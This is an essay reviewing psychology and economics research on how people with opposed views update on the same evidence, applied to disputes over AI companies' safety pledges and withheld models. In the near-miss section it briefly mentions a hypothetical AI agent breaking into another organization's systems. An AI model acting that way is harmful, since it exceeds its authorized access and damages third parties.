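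Rabin and Schrag also describe the mistake of treating one's own interpretation of unclear evidence as new evidence. A teacher may reasonably use what she knows about a student to interpret an unclear exam answer, but she should not then treat the grade as further evidence of the student's ability. Similarly, a critic who distrusts a company may have good reason to interpret a vague clause in its policy as a loophole, but she would be wrong to then count the loophole as another reason for distrust.

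### Wanting a conclusion to be true

The person in Rabin and Schrag's model favours what she already believes, even if she would prefer it to be false. The political scientist Andrew Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, starts from preferences instead. In his model, a person settles on the conclusion x that gives the highest total of

log f(x | s) + v(x)

where f measures how plausible x is after the evidence s, and v measures how much she wants to believe it. Little does not suppose that people consciously do this calculation. It represents a compromise between being accurate and being comfortable.

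He distinguishes core beliefs, which a person wants to be true, from auxiliary beliefs, which she has no wish about. A reader who likes a politician may conclude that a newspaper is biased after it reports on her corruption, although he doesn't care about the newspaper. Believing in the bias makes it more plausible that the politician is honest. In the version of the model with normal distributions, the distortions are

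core belief: v′ × variance

auxiliary belief: v′ × covariance

Here v′ is how strongly the person wants to move her core belief a little further. The variance is how uncertain she remains about that belief after seeing the evidence, and the covariance is how closely the two beliefs are then related. People therefore distort their beliefs more when they know less, which is a concern when they judge the private motives of a company's leaders.

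Suppose an employee wants to think well of those leaders but doesn't care what she believes about pauses. After the company drops its pledge, the leaders look better if a lone pause would have been useless, so the covariance is negative. If she rates both on 100-point scales, with v′ at 0.05, a variance of 100 and a covariance of −60, she will rate the leaders 5 points too high and the value of a lone pause 3 points too low.

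This is a serious problem for anyone who explains disagreements by different assumptions. The employee's low opinion of pauses seems to justify her trust in the leaders, but her wish to trust them helped produce that opinion. Measuring her assumptions before the next event would not fully solve the problem. Little points out that two people with the same prior and the same evidence may reach different conclusions because they want different things. A researcher who surveys them afterwards will record different priors, and may then use these to explain their reactions to the next piece of news. Experiments that vary the motive itself are more likely to detect its influence.

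People in Little's model still respond to evidence. When a person always prefers a higher opinion of something, but with diminishing returns, the better the news, the higher her opinion. But her opinion falls less than it should, and the distortion is largest when the news is bad.

### Doubting how the evidence arose

Some apparent bias may come from distrust. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) describe a person who is told how a signal arises but isn't sure the description is right. She gives the description a weight τ, her level of trust, and the remaining weight to an alternative account. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

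Suppose a company says that 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass its test. If that is accurate, a pass should multiply the odds that a model is safe by 9. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is accurate and a 50% chance that the company would report a pass whatever the result. She therefore expects a reported pass for 95% of safe models and 55% of dangerous ones, so a reported pass multiplies her odds by only about 1.7.

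Suppose the company reports a rarer result, which it says occurs with 9% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones. The company's likelihood ratio is still 9. If the observer again suspects that it would report the result regardless, her ratio falls to about 1.08, because such an unusual result makes her suspicion more plausible. Someone who trusted the company completely would update equally on both results. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which participants updated less, on average, when a signal was rarer but had the same likelihood ratio.

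Limited trust can also make strong opinions stronger. Suppose signals are right 80% of the time, but people think there is only a 50% chance that this is true and a 50% chance that the signals are coin flips. Someone who starts at 90% will end up at 91.4% on average, and someone who starts at 10% will end up at 8.6%. They have the same doubts about the source, and neither wants a particular answer. A signal against a firm opinion seems more likely to have come from an unreliable source, so they discount it. They drift only because the source is better than they think. If their distrust were accurate, their beliefs would satisfy the martingale property, so we can't tell whether they are biased without knowing how reliable the source is.

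Responses to mixed evidence are harder for this model to explain. If people with opposite opinions share the same doubts, one signal for a claim and one against it can't make both sides more confident. Noor and Yang show that both sides could become more confident only if they had different alternative accounts, each related to what that side already believed. Rabin and Schrag's model doesn't require this difference, because each side can misread the signal it doesn't expect.

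### Predictions that separate the models

| Explanation | Why people move apart | Prediction the other explanations do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Different assumptions | They disagree about a background fact that determines what the event means | Reliable information about that fact makes everyone react in the same direction |
| Ambiguous evidence | A flaw is easier to interpret than a failure to find one | People drift towards whatever they are searching for, even if they start undecided and have no preference |
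| Misread signals | They mistake contrary evidence for support | The same signals in a different order lead to different final beliefs, and unwelcome beliefs grow stronger as easily as welcome ones |
| Wishful conclusions | They trade some accuracy for a belief they prefer | People accept welcome news even when it contradicts their current belief, and rewards for accuracy reduce the distortion |
| Limited trust | They doubt the stated account of how the evidence arose | Making a signal rarer changes its effect, even when its stated likelihood ratio stays the same |

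## Studies in which people with opposed views saw the same evidence

For half a century, psychologists have tested how people with opposed views react to the same evidence, usually with students or online volunteers and on topics like the death penalty. The closest precedent for disputes about AI companies is research on how people react to accidents that safeguards stopped in time.

### Breakdowns that safeguards contained

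In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) reported three studies in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had not caused a catastrophe. Supporters stressed that the safeguards had worked, while opponents stressed that the breakdown had happened at all. As Jern and colleagues describe the results, after reading about a real nuclear power breakdown, supporters were more certain that nuclear power is safe and opponents were more certain that it is unsafe, a pattern called belief polarization.

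The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant divided Americans in much the same way. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, some people were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, but others believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Overall, opinion moved slightly against nuclear power. More people still favoured building new plants than opposed it, but by a narrower margin.

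Jern and colleagues suggest that Plous's two groups may have had different ideas of what a safe system looks like. Someone with a "fault-tolerant" view expects even a safe plant to have breakdowns and to contain them. Someone with a "fault-free" view treats any breakdown as a sign of danger.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose everyone agrees that an unsafe plant has a 40% chance of a breakdown in a given year and would contain 40% of its breakdowns, while a safe plant would contain 95%. A supporter thinks a safe plant has a 20% chance of a breakdown, and an opponent thinks it has only a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio for safety is then the ratio for the breakdown multiplied by the ratio for its containment:

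Supporter: (0.20 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.40) = 1.19

Opponent: (0.02 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.40) = 0.12

Both count the breakdown against the plant and the containment in its favour. If the supporter starts out 80% confident that the plant is safe, he rises to 83%, while an opponent who starts at 30% falls to 5%. But if the supporter thought that unsafe plants contained half of their breakdowns, his ratio would drop to 0.95 and he too would lose a little confidence. The explanation therefore works only if supporters hold fairly specific beliefs, and nobody knows whether Plous's participants held them. Jern and colleagues say only that such an account may be possible.

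There is some evidence that the two sides of the nuclear debate did hold different assumptions about how far officials could be trusted. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a school near a nuclear plant. Supporters knew as many facts about nuclear power as opponents did, but they had more trust in what government and industry officials told them. The survey can't show whether trust led these students to support nuclear power or supporting it led them to trust officials.

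Like Plous's breakdowns, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra involved a failure and a safeguard that caught it. The model failed its safety tests, and the company then withheld it. An observer who expects even careful developers to train some bad models will give more weight to the decision to withhold it. Experts know far more about AI than Plous's readers learned about the breakdowns from a short description, but they don't agree on how often a careful developer's models fail. The comparison is weaker for a safety retreat such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, because no safeguard caught anything.

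### Luck and safeguards

Plous's participants may also have noticed different things. Research on near misses, in which chance helps prevent a disaster, suggests that the way people describe an event to themselves can change how dangerous it seems.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, a feeling they distinguish from the calculated statistical risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012, abstract quoted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimated the danger and took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise in the hazard, so knowledge alone may not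 protect experts from it.

A reader of Schneier's blog gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal had burned partly through on flights before the fatal launch. Some people concluded that the missions were safe because the seal had held, when they could have concluded that the shuttle was operating outside safe conditions.

These researchers did not divide people into supporters and opponents, so their results don't show polarization, but they suggest an alternative to Jern and colleagues' explanation. Two people could agree on how often safe plants break down and still react differently because one was thinking about the failure and the other about the rescue. In that case, at least one of them has left out part of the evidence.

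When an AI company avoids harm, that is evidence that its procedures work only if a safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the harm. Withholding a model after testers find a fault is such evidence, but a case where an AI agent breaks into another organization's systems and happens to do little damage is not. The research probably applies best to employees, who see many near misses that outsiders never hear about and could easily come to see them as a record of success.

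### The death penalty experiment

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on polarization in 1979. They surveyed 151 undergraduates at Stanford University and selected 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the design in detail.

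The students first saw a card with a study's result and reported how their views had changed. They then read about its methods, along with criticisms and replies. After rating the study's quality and writing about their reasons, they reported again how their views had changed. They did the same for the second study.

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each rated the study they agreed with more highly. By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to it, and opponents more hostile. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same pattern, with larger reported changes.

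| Average on a scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted the pro-deterrence study seemed | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

After seeing only the result cards, both groups of students in 1979 reported moving towards each study's conclusion, even when they disliked it. The card for the pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by 1.9 points among supporters and 0.7 among opponents, and the other card lowered it by 0.9 points among supporters and 1.6 among opponents. The groups' views diverged after they had read the details and criticisms. This suggests that argument about a study's methods, which gave each side reasons to discount the unwelcome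 result, divided them more than the result itself did.

Jern and colleagues also looked at the order in which the students read the studies. After reading one complete study, both groups had moved in the same direction, though by different amounts. They had moved in opposite directions overall only after reading the second. This happened whichever study came first. When the study against deterrence came second, supporters became slightly more confident in deterrence after reading it. Lord, Ross and Lepper did not report how much individual answers varied, so this may have been chance.

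The experiment's measure of change has a serious weakness. The students estimated how far their own views had moved, and a person who has just spent an hour criticizing one side may well feel more convinced than she is. Later researchers compared the views people gave before and after seeing the evidence. Guess and Coppock report that no replication using this direct measure has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization when people reported changes in their own attitudes to the death penalty, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme views.

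Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), separated two changes that earlier researchers had counted together. They regard a move from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, and they call a move from no view to a moderate one "articulating a position". They found that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently. They also found signs that people's views shift because they have engaged with the subject, whether or not they have seen new evidence.

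This distinction changes how to read an example in *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026). In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before the US Senate committee considering his nomination to the Supreme Court. Beforehand, 32% of Americans in a poll believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days afterwards, 45% believed her, 33% believed him and 22% were unsure. Freeborn and colleagues treat this as evidence that opinions moved further apart. But the share of undecided people fell by 20 percentage points, which accounts for all the growth in the two camps. The figures are therefore consistent with nobody who had already taken a side changing their confidence.

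Both problems affect the record of reactions to Anthropic. The few people who said the February 2026 revision had changed their minds were estimating how much their own views had changed, as the Stanford students were. Some people who seemed to join opposing camps may have had no firm opinion of the scaling policy until they had to write about it.

### Explanations that do not involve motives

Jern and colleagues describe two ways Lord, Ross and Lepper's students could have reasoned correctly and still moved apart in their views. In one, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob thinks it probably doesn't, and that most experts probably think it does. Both believe that researchers' opinions can influence their results. If the experts are right, 90% of studies will reach the correct conclusion, but if they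 are wrong, their bias will offset the truth and studies will split evenly.

Alice and Bob then see one study on each side. Such a conflict is more likely if the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, she takes the conflict as a sign that she is right, and her confidence rises to 88%. Bob reasons the same way, and his confidence in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%.

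The other explanation concerns the size of the effect. Suppose someone who thinks the death penalty probably has a very strong effect reads one study that finds a very strong effect and another that finds a very weak one. She has good reason to consider the second study a fluke. With the numbers that Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence that the death penalty is effective rises from 80% to 85%, while the confidence of someone with the opposite expectations falls from 20% to 15%.

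Jern and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an experiment by Daniel Batson (1975), who gave people a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of their Christian beliefs, and more religious readers became more certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that devout Christians may expect others to challenge their faith, so a challenge confirms their worldview. This is less convincing than their account of the death penalty experiment, because it treats the story as just another challenge to Christians and ignores its content, which was that the central claim of their religion was false.

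Jern and colleagues conclude only that the results alone can't prove irrationality, not that any of these explanations is correct. The explanations depend on assumptions that the experimenters neither supplied nor measured. They also don't explain why, in two other experiments, only people with strong prior opinions moved apart. If the students' reported changes were partly an illusion, some of the movement that the explanations account for may not have happened.

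The example of Alice and Bob could apply to AI safety if a company's critics and defenders each think that most experts disagree with them, which a researcher could check by asking them. The explanation based on size seems less relevant to a single event such as a dropped pledge, because nobody has to reconcile two measurements.

### An experiment with assigned beliefs

Jern and colleagues designed an experiment that supplied participants' background beliefs, so the researchers did not have to guess them. They recruited 417 people online and asked them to diagnose an imaginary patient who had one of four diseases. Two of the diseases belonged to a class called "allozedic" and two to a class called "hypozedic". A chart showed how common each disease was among people with the patient's symptoms. Participants said which class was more likely and how sure they were, then saw two contradictory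 test results and answered again.

One group saw a result indicating the most common disease, which belonged to the more likely class, and a result indicating the rarest disease, which belonged to the less likely class. These participants should have dismissed the second result as an error and become more confident in their first answer. Another group saw results indicating the less common disease in the more likely class and the more common disease in the less likely class. They should have become less confident. A control group saw results that indicated only the two classes, not specific diseases, so their confidence should not have changed.

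The researchers also reminded some participants that both tests could not be right and asked them to choose the more accurate one. Of the people who should have become surer, 43% did so in this group and 22% in the control group. Of those who should have become less sure, 63% did so in this group and 39% in the control group. Both differences were statistically significant. So the assigned beliefs influenced which way people moved, but many still moved the wrong way. In the control group, people who should have become surer most often became less sure.

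Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated the experiment with 314 American adults and measured how much their certainty changed. In the condition meant to polarize, an ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65% to 83%. In practice, 45% of participants in that condition became more certain, compared with 31% of the control group. But the average change in certainty was only about 2 points higher than in the control group on a scale from −100 to 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the condition meant to reduce confidence, the average change was 32 points lower than in the control group. A second experiment with 1,206 people and more realistic stories gave similar results.

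Gelpí and colleagues found that participants' answers best matched a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. In this task, that limit made people polarize less than they should have. When results conflict, people also seem to find it easier to lose confidence than to work out that one result is probably wrong.

These results give mixed support to the idea that expert observers of AI companies disagree because they start from different assumptions. People can reach opposite conclusions when only their background beliefs differ, even about imaginary diseases in which they have no stake. But the average effect was tiny, even though the researchers had chosen the task to produce it. Experts have had years to work out what a dropped pledge would mean on their own assumptions, and may do so more fully than volunteers who spend a few minutes on an unfamiliar puzzle.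 No one has repeated the experiment with experts in their own field.

### Rating an argument and changing one's mind

People reliably rate arguments they agree with as stronger. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. This does not imply that opposing camps will move apart, although many writers take it as evidence that they will.

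Suppose a company's supporter triples her odds that it is trustworthy after a favourable report, but multiplies them by only 2/3 after an equally strong unfavourable one. A critic multiplies his odds by 3/2 after the favourable report and by 1/3 after the unfavourable one. If they see only the unfavourable report, both lose trust in the company, but she loses less. If they see both reports, her odds double (3 × 2/3) and his halve (3/2 × 1/3). Uneven weighting can therefore move people's beliefs in opposite directions when the evidence is mixed, but not when it all points the same way.

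People's opinions usually don't polarize, even when the evidence is mixed. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, asked 124 students about six issues, including abortion, climate change and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments on each of three issues. All six supported a policy on one issue, all six opposed it on another, and the arguments on the third were evenly divided. The students rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, just as the Stanford students had. But one-sided arguments moved opinions toward the side they favored, and mixed arguments left the average opinion unchanged, with no sign of polarization.

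The students also tended to become more moderate on all the issues, including those they had read nothing about. A researcher who hadn't measured opinions on those unread issues might have concluded that the arguments made people more moderate. Students moved towards the arguments they rated highly, whether or not they had agreed with them at the start.

Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) reports three larger experiments in which the researchers randomly assigned people different evidence. This let them compare people who saw contrary evidence with similar people who did not, which Lord, Ross and Lepper's design did not allow.

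In the first study, a representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw invented evidence that gun control reduces violence, invented evidence that it increases violence, or no evidence. The researchers ran the study in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when they might have expected people to be especially defensive. Opinions on specific policies hardly moved. On the general question of stricter laws, the evidence against gun control lowered support among its supporters by 7 or 8 percentage points, the opposite of the effect expected from defensive reasoning.

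In the second, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. After adjusting for participants' earlier opinions and other characteristics, Guess and Coppock estimated that two videos in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage preferred by opponents of an increase by 60 cents an hour and that preferred by supporters by $1.40. Two videos against an increase lowered the two groups' preferred wages by 70 cents and $1.70, respectively.

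The third experiment, which included the repeat of the Stanford procedure, involved 683 people with clear views on the death penalty. Each read two studies, which could support deterrence, contradict it or be inconclusive. People who read two studies supporting deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more on a seven-point scale than people who read two against it, and the difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. People who read one study for deterrence and one against believed in it about 0.3 points more than people who read two inconclusive ones. This held for both supporters and opponents, though the difference was statistically significant only among opponents. If mixed evidence had polarized the two groups, opponents who read it should have believed in deterrence less.

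Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved the other way. In the minimum wage experiment, one combination of opposing videos left opinions more widely spread than neutral videos about routine details of minimum wage law did. Some people may have rejected the evidence, or some may just have responded to it more than others.

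*Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) reviews this and similar research. In one series of experiments, with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, researchers found no case of people becoming more confident in a false belief after a correction. Tappin and Gadsby also argue that uneven ratings are compatible with Bayesian reasoning, since a surprising claim is more likely to come from a flawed study. Lord, Ross and Lepper also considered this reasonable. They objected that the students in their study then treated the resulting judgement as new support for the belief that had produced it, the same mistake that Rabin and Schrag later described.

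People's factual beliefs can also change differently from their attitudes. Tappin and Gadsby describe French supporters of Marine Le Pen who accepted corrected facts about immigration but still planned to vote for her. In another experiment, people's general attitudes diverged after they read conflicting studies about stereotypes of gay people, but their factual beliefs did not. Similarly, a critic and a defender of an AI company might learn the same facts from a revised policy and agree more closely on what the company is likely to do, while the critic comes to like the company less and the defender comes to like it more.

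When people react publicly to AI companies, they are mostly rating arguments. If someone calls Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge feeble, her criticism is poor evidence of whether her view of the company has changed. The experiments suggest she may have moved slightly towards the company's position while criticizing it.

These findings may not apply to experts, because most participants were reading about issues they hadn't studied professionally and none had a public record to defend. Jern and colleagues mention two experiments, one on political issues and one on the assassination of President Kennedy, in which only people with strong opinions moved further apart. But the most committed students in Bardolph and Coulson's study did not change their views. The evidence suggests that firmly committed people are more likely to change their views very little than to change them in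 the wrong direction, with some exceptions. Experts also choose much of what they read, so two who say they are reacting to the same announcement may have learned about it from very different commentaries.

### Persuasion in online debate

Freeborn and colleagues studied arguments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards a badge to the commenter who persuaded them. The data consisted of 3,051 original posts and more than 293,000 comments.

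The researchers used a language model to label replies with ten kinds of strategy, then estimated how each related to winning a badge. Conceding points and offering compromises had the strongest positive association (a coefficient of 0.86), followed by showing empathy (0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) had negative associations. Logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative association (−0.16).

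Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a direct challenge draws attention to the background beliefs on which two people differ, so each interprets the evidence in a way that increases the disagreement. A concession may bring some of those beliefs closer together first. This fits Freeborn's earlier model of how rational people form camps, but the researchers did not measure anyone's background beliefs. The associations may also have a simpler cause, which is that a commenter who already agrees with half of a post can concede more and needs to change less of the poster's view. The concession itself might not be what persuades the poster.

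The measurements are also rough. A badge doesn't record a small or private change of mind, and people did only limited checking of the labels. The researchers also asked language models to read part of each discussion and predict whether it would end in a badge. Even after adjustment, these predictions scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast.

People in the dispute over Anthropic's policy argue in writing and at length, as people on Change My View do, so the format of this study is closer to the dispute than that of the laboratory experiments. However, people on Change My View have asked others to change their minds, and they usually write under pseudonyms. Someone defending an employer or a long-held prediction under their own name has more to lose by giving way. One participant did give way, telling Habryka, a critic who had himself conceded that the old policy was unworkable,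 that his view of scaling policies had "aged better than mine". That matches the pattern on Reddit, but the participant had also spent more than two years watching what happened to the policies.

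## Experiments that separate motivated reasoning from differing assumptions

Researchers can rarely tell whether someone who rejects unwelcome evidence does so because it is unwelcome. Druckman and McGrath call this problem observational equivalence, and their imagined climate sceptic is an example.

In an experiment, Bolsen and Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message strengthened belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans with little knowledge, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have been defending their opinion, or they may already have distrusted climate scientists. Even when a message shifts people's beliefs in the opposite direction, the shift doesn't show which explanation is right, because strong enough distrust of the source can justify it too.

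Asking people what they believe beforehand only partly solves the problem. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually believe the things they want to be true. A Democrat who hears that crime fell under a Democratic president hears news she both hoped for and expected. To separate hope from expectation, a researcher needs news that is welcome but no more expected than its opposite.

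### A message that teaches a Bayesian nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) found a way to produce such news. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

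A computer then randomly chose either "True News", which always sent correct messages, or "Fake News", which always sent wrong ones. The participant read a message that the answer was greater or less than her guess, but did not learn which source had sent it. She then estimated the chance that it came from True News.

Suppose she guessed 50 and reads that the answer is greater. True News sends this message if the answer is above 50, which by her own account has a 50% chance. Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50, which also has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is

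0.5 / 0.5 = 1

so the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less than 50.

The method depends on comparing the answer with each person's own median. If everyone had read that the answer was greater than 45, a participant who thought this 80% likely would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and good reason to trust the source. Another who thought it 20% likely would have had equally good reason to distrust it, so their disagreement would have looked like bias even though both had reasoned correctly. Thaler's messages remove this difference because each participant thinks the answer is 50% likely to be above their own median, which makes the ratio 1. The messages also rule out some unmotivated errors, such as updating too little on all evidence, because a person who gives too little weight to a ratio of 1 still has no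 reason to change their trust in the source.

People's wishes can still affect which message they trust. Republicans presumably want to believe that crime rose under Obama, and Democrats that it fell. If Republicans trust the "greater" message more and Democrats trust the "less" message more, neither their earlier beliefs about crime nor their views of the media can easily explain the difference.

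Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed his attention and comprehension checks. The main analysis left out 90 who liked both parties equally. The questions covered nine political topics, including gun laws, refugees, racial discrimination and social mobility. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

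On average, participants thought a message favouring their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one against it. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted favourable messages about 4 points more and unfavourable ones about 5 points less. They also put more trust in messages saying they had done better than other participants. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

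The participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points. Their original guesses often erred in the direction they preferred, and a false message always pushed them further in the direction of their error. The half of participants who could revise their guesses were more likely to follow a message if it favoured their party, and more likely to follow it if it led them away from the average guess rather than towards it. People's beliefs can therefore diverge in response to messages that should have had no effect on them.

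Some of the beliefs people favoured were unpleasant. Thaler expected Democrats to favour evidence of severe racial discrimination and Republicans to favour evidence of rising crime, and in general they favoured bad news that supported their side. Similarly, a person who dreads an AI catastrophe may be motivated to believe one is coming if she has warned about it for years.

### How much Thaler's result can bear

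A gap of 9 points is modest. Someone would show it if she treated a welcome message as 1.2 times as probable from True News as from Fake News, and an unwelcome message as 1.2 times as probable from Fake News as from True News. Most real evidence is stronger than that, and Thaler expects precise information to bring even motivated people closer together. But a small bias can accumulate. If an observer multiplied her odds that a company was trustworthy by an undeserved 1.2 after each of ten ambiguous announcements, those odds would end up about six times too high. Thaler did not test repeated news about one question.

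Thaler tested several other explanations. Participants might have given the mean of their beliefs instead of the median, but the results were similar among people whose guesses lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. Participants might also have rated messages insincerely to cheer for their party. Thaler argues that their first guesses would then already have expressed that preference, so they would have had no reason to move further towards their party in their second guesses.

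A harder explanation to exclude is that a participant's hurried first guess was less partisan than her considered opinion, and the second screen prompted her to think again. A small slip would be enough to produce the whole effect. If she thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on her party's side of her guess, correct reasoning would give a likelihood ratio of 0.545 / 0.455, or about 1.2, and hence a gap of 9 points. Thaler found that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but this is a weak check, because a second look at the question could have affected both times equally. However, the explanation does require first guesses to err against the participant's own party on most of the topics.

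The experiment also jointly tests whether wishes distort judgement and whether Thaler identified those wishes correctly. Party loyalty is a good guide to what Americans want to believe about gun laws, but it would be harder to predict what a former employee of an AI company wants to believe about that company.

### Counting the same good news twice

A motive can also affect side judgements, such as whether a second report adds anything to the first. People often see the same news in several places and have to decide how many independent sources it has. In *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022), participants took a short intelligence test and then received two reports on whether they had scored in the top half. Each report was right two thirds of the time. The second was equally likely to be a new report or a repeat of the first.

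If both signals agree, a repeat becomes more likely, because a repeat always agrees and a new report sometimes doesn't. For a person who began with a 50% chance of being in the top half, a new report would agree with the first five times in nine. The chance that the second signal is new therefore falls from 50% to

(5/9) / (1 + 5/9) = 36%

The exact figure depends on a participant's confidence in her score, but always lies between 25% and 40%. Participants generally overestimated it. The 444 people in the main group whose signals agreed also gave estimates about 4 points higher when the news was good than when it was bad, after adjustment for what Bayes' rule implied. They were more willing to treat repeated good news as two separate signals.

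Bolte and Fan gave another group signals about which kind of ball a computer had drawn, a question nobody had reason to care about. The gap disappeared among the 454 people in that group whose signals agreed. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and participants showed no such bias when they only had to guess whether the second signal was new.

The bias also had no noticeable effect on what people concluded about their own scores. They gave good and bad news almost equal weight, roughly 0.6 of what Bayes' rule required in each case. Bolte and Fan think the effect on such a simple problem was too small to detect and might grow with more signals. In Little's model, people distort a side belief to protect one they care about. So far, Bolte and Fan's result supports only the first part of this, since they found distortion in the side belief but no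 measurable protection.

### Whether able reasoners are more biased

Expert observers of AI companies are presumably better than most people at analysing evidence. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that this skill can push people's views further apart. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, he explained that an ordinary person's mistake about climate change does her almost no harm, because her vote and purchases are too small to affect the climate, but disagreeing with her friends and colleagues may harm her a great deal. So it is rational for her to interpret evidence in ways that keep her beliefs in line with her group's, and someone who understands technical evidence well can do this more effectively.

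Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which a person judges evidence by whether it fits what she already believes. In his account, loyalty to a group shapes both the earlier belief and the judgement of new evidence, so the two match without one causing the other. If so, people can be biased about a new technology before they have a real opinion of it.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 2013 experiment in which Kahan gave Americans the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its questions each have an obvious but wrong answer, so a high score suggests that a person stops to think. Kahan told some participants that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others that sceptics do, implying that the higher-scoring group was more open-minded. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when told that believers scored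 higher, and those on the right when told that sceptics did. The division was widest among participants who had scored highest themselves.

Tappin and colleagues point out that Kahan's two versions differed in more than their appeal to a person's loyalties. A left-wing participant who already thinks believers are more reflective has reason to doubt a test that finds the opposite. High scorers may simply pay more attention to whether new information fits what they know. Ratings of evidence can also be a poor guide to belief. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking coffee to a disease, but still became substantially more worried about getting it.

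Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs. In their first study, 501 Americans gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it was correct two times in three, and later they judged all the statements again. This allowed the researchers to calculate what each answer should have been. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have ended at

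(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%

If she answered 80%, she had gone 5 points too far.

People who scored higher on the reflection test came closer to the correct answers, though the association was fairly weak. A second study with 1,004 people gave a similar result. Its participants estimated the accuracy of the signals themselves, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate the correct answers. A person who began at 70% and thought the signals were right 80% of the time should have reached 90% after seeing TRUE. If she thought they were right only 55% of the time, she should have reached 74%.

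In both studies, higher scorers responded more strongly than lower scorers did to signals that favoured their party, relative to signals against it. This seems to favour Kahan, but the comparison with Bayes' rule changes the interpretation. In the first study, low scorers reacted too much to unwelcome signals and too little to welcome ones, as if they were biased against their own party. High scorers mostly lacked this error and did not clearly favour welcome signals. The low scorers' pattern may be noise. They more often moved in the opposite direction to the signal, and if a person has confidently accepted a statement and then answers carelessly the second time, her second answer is likely to be lower than her first.

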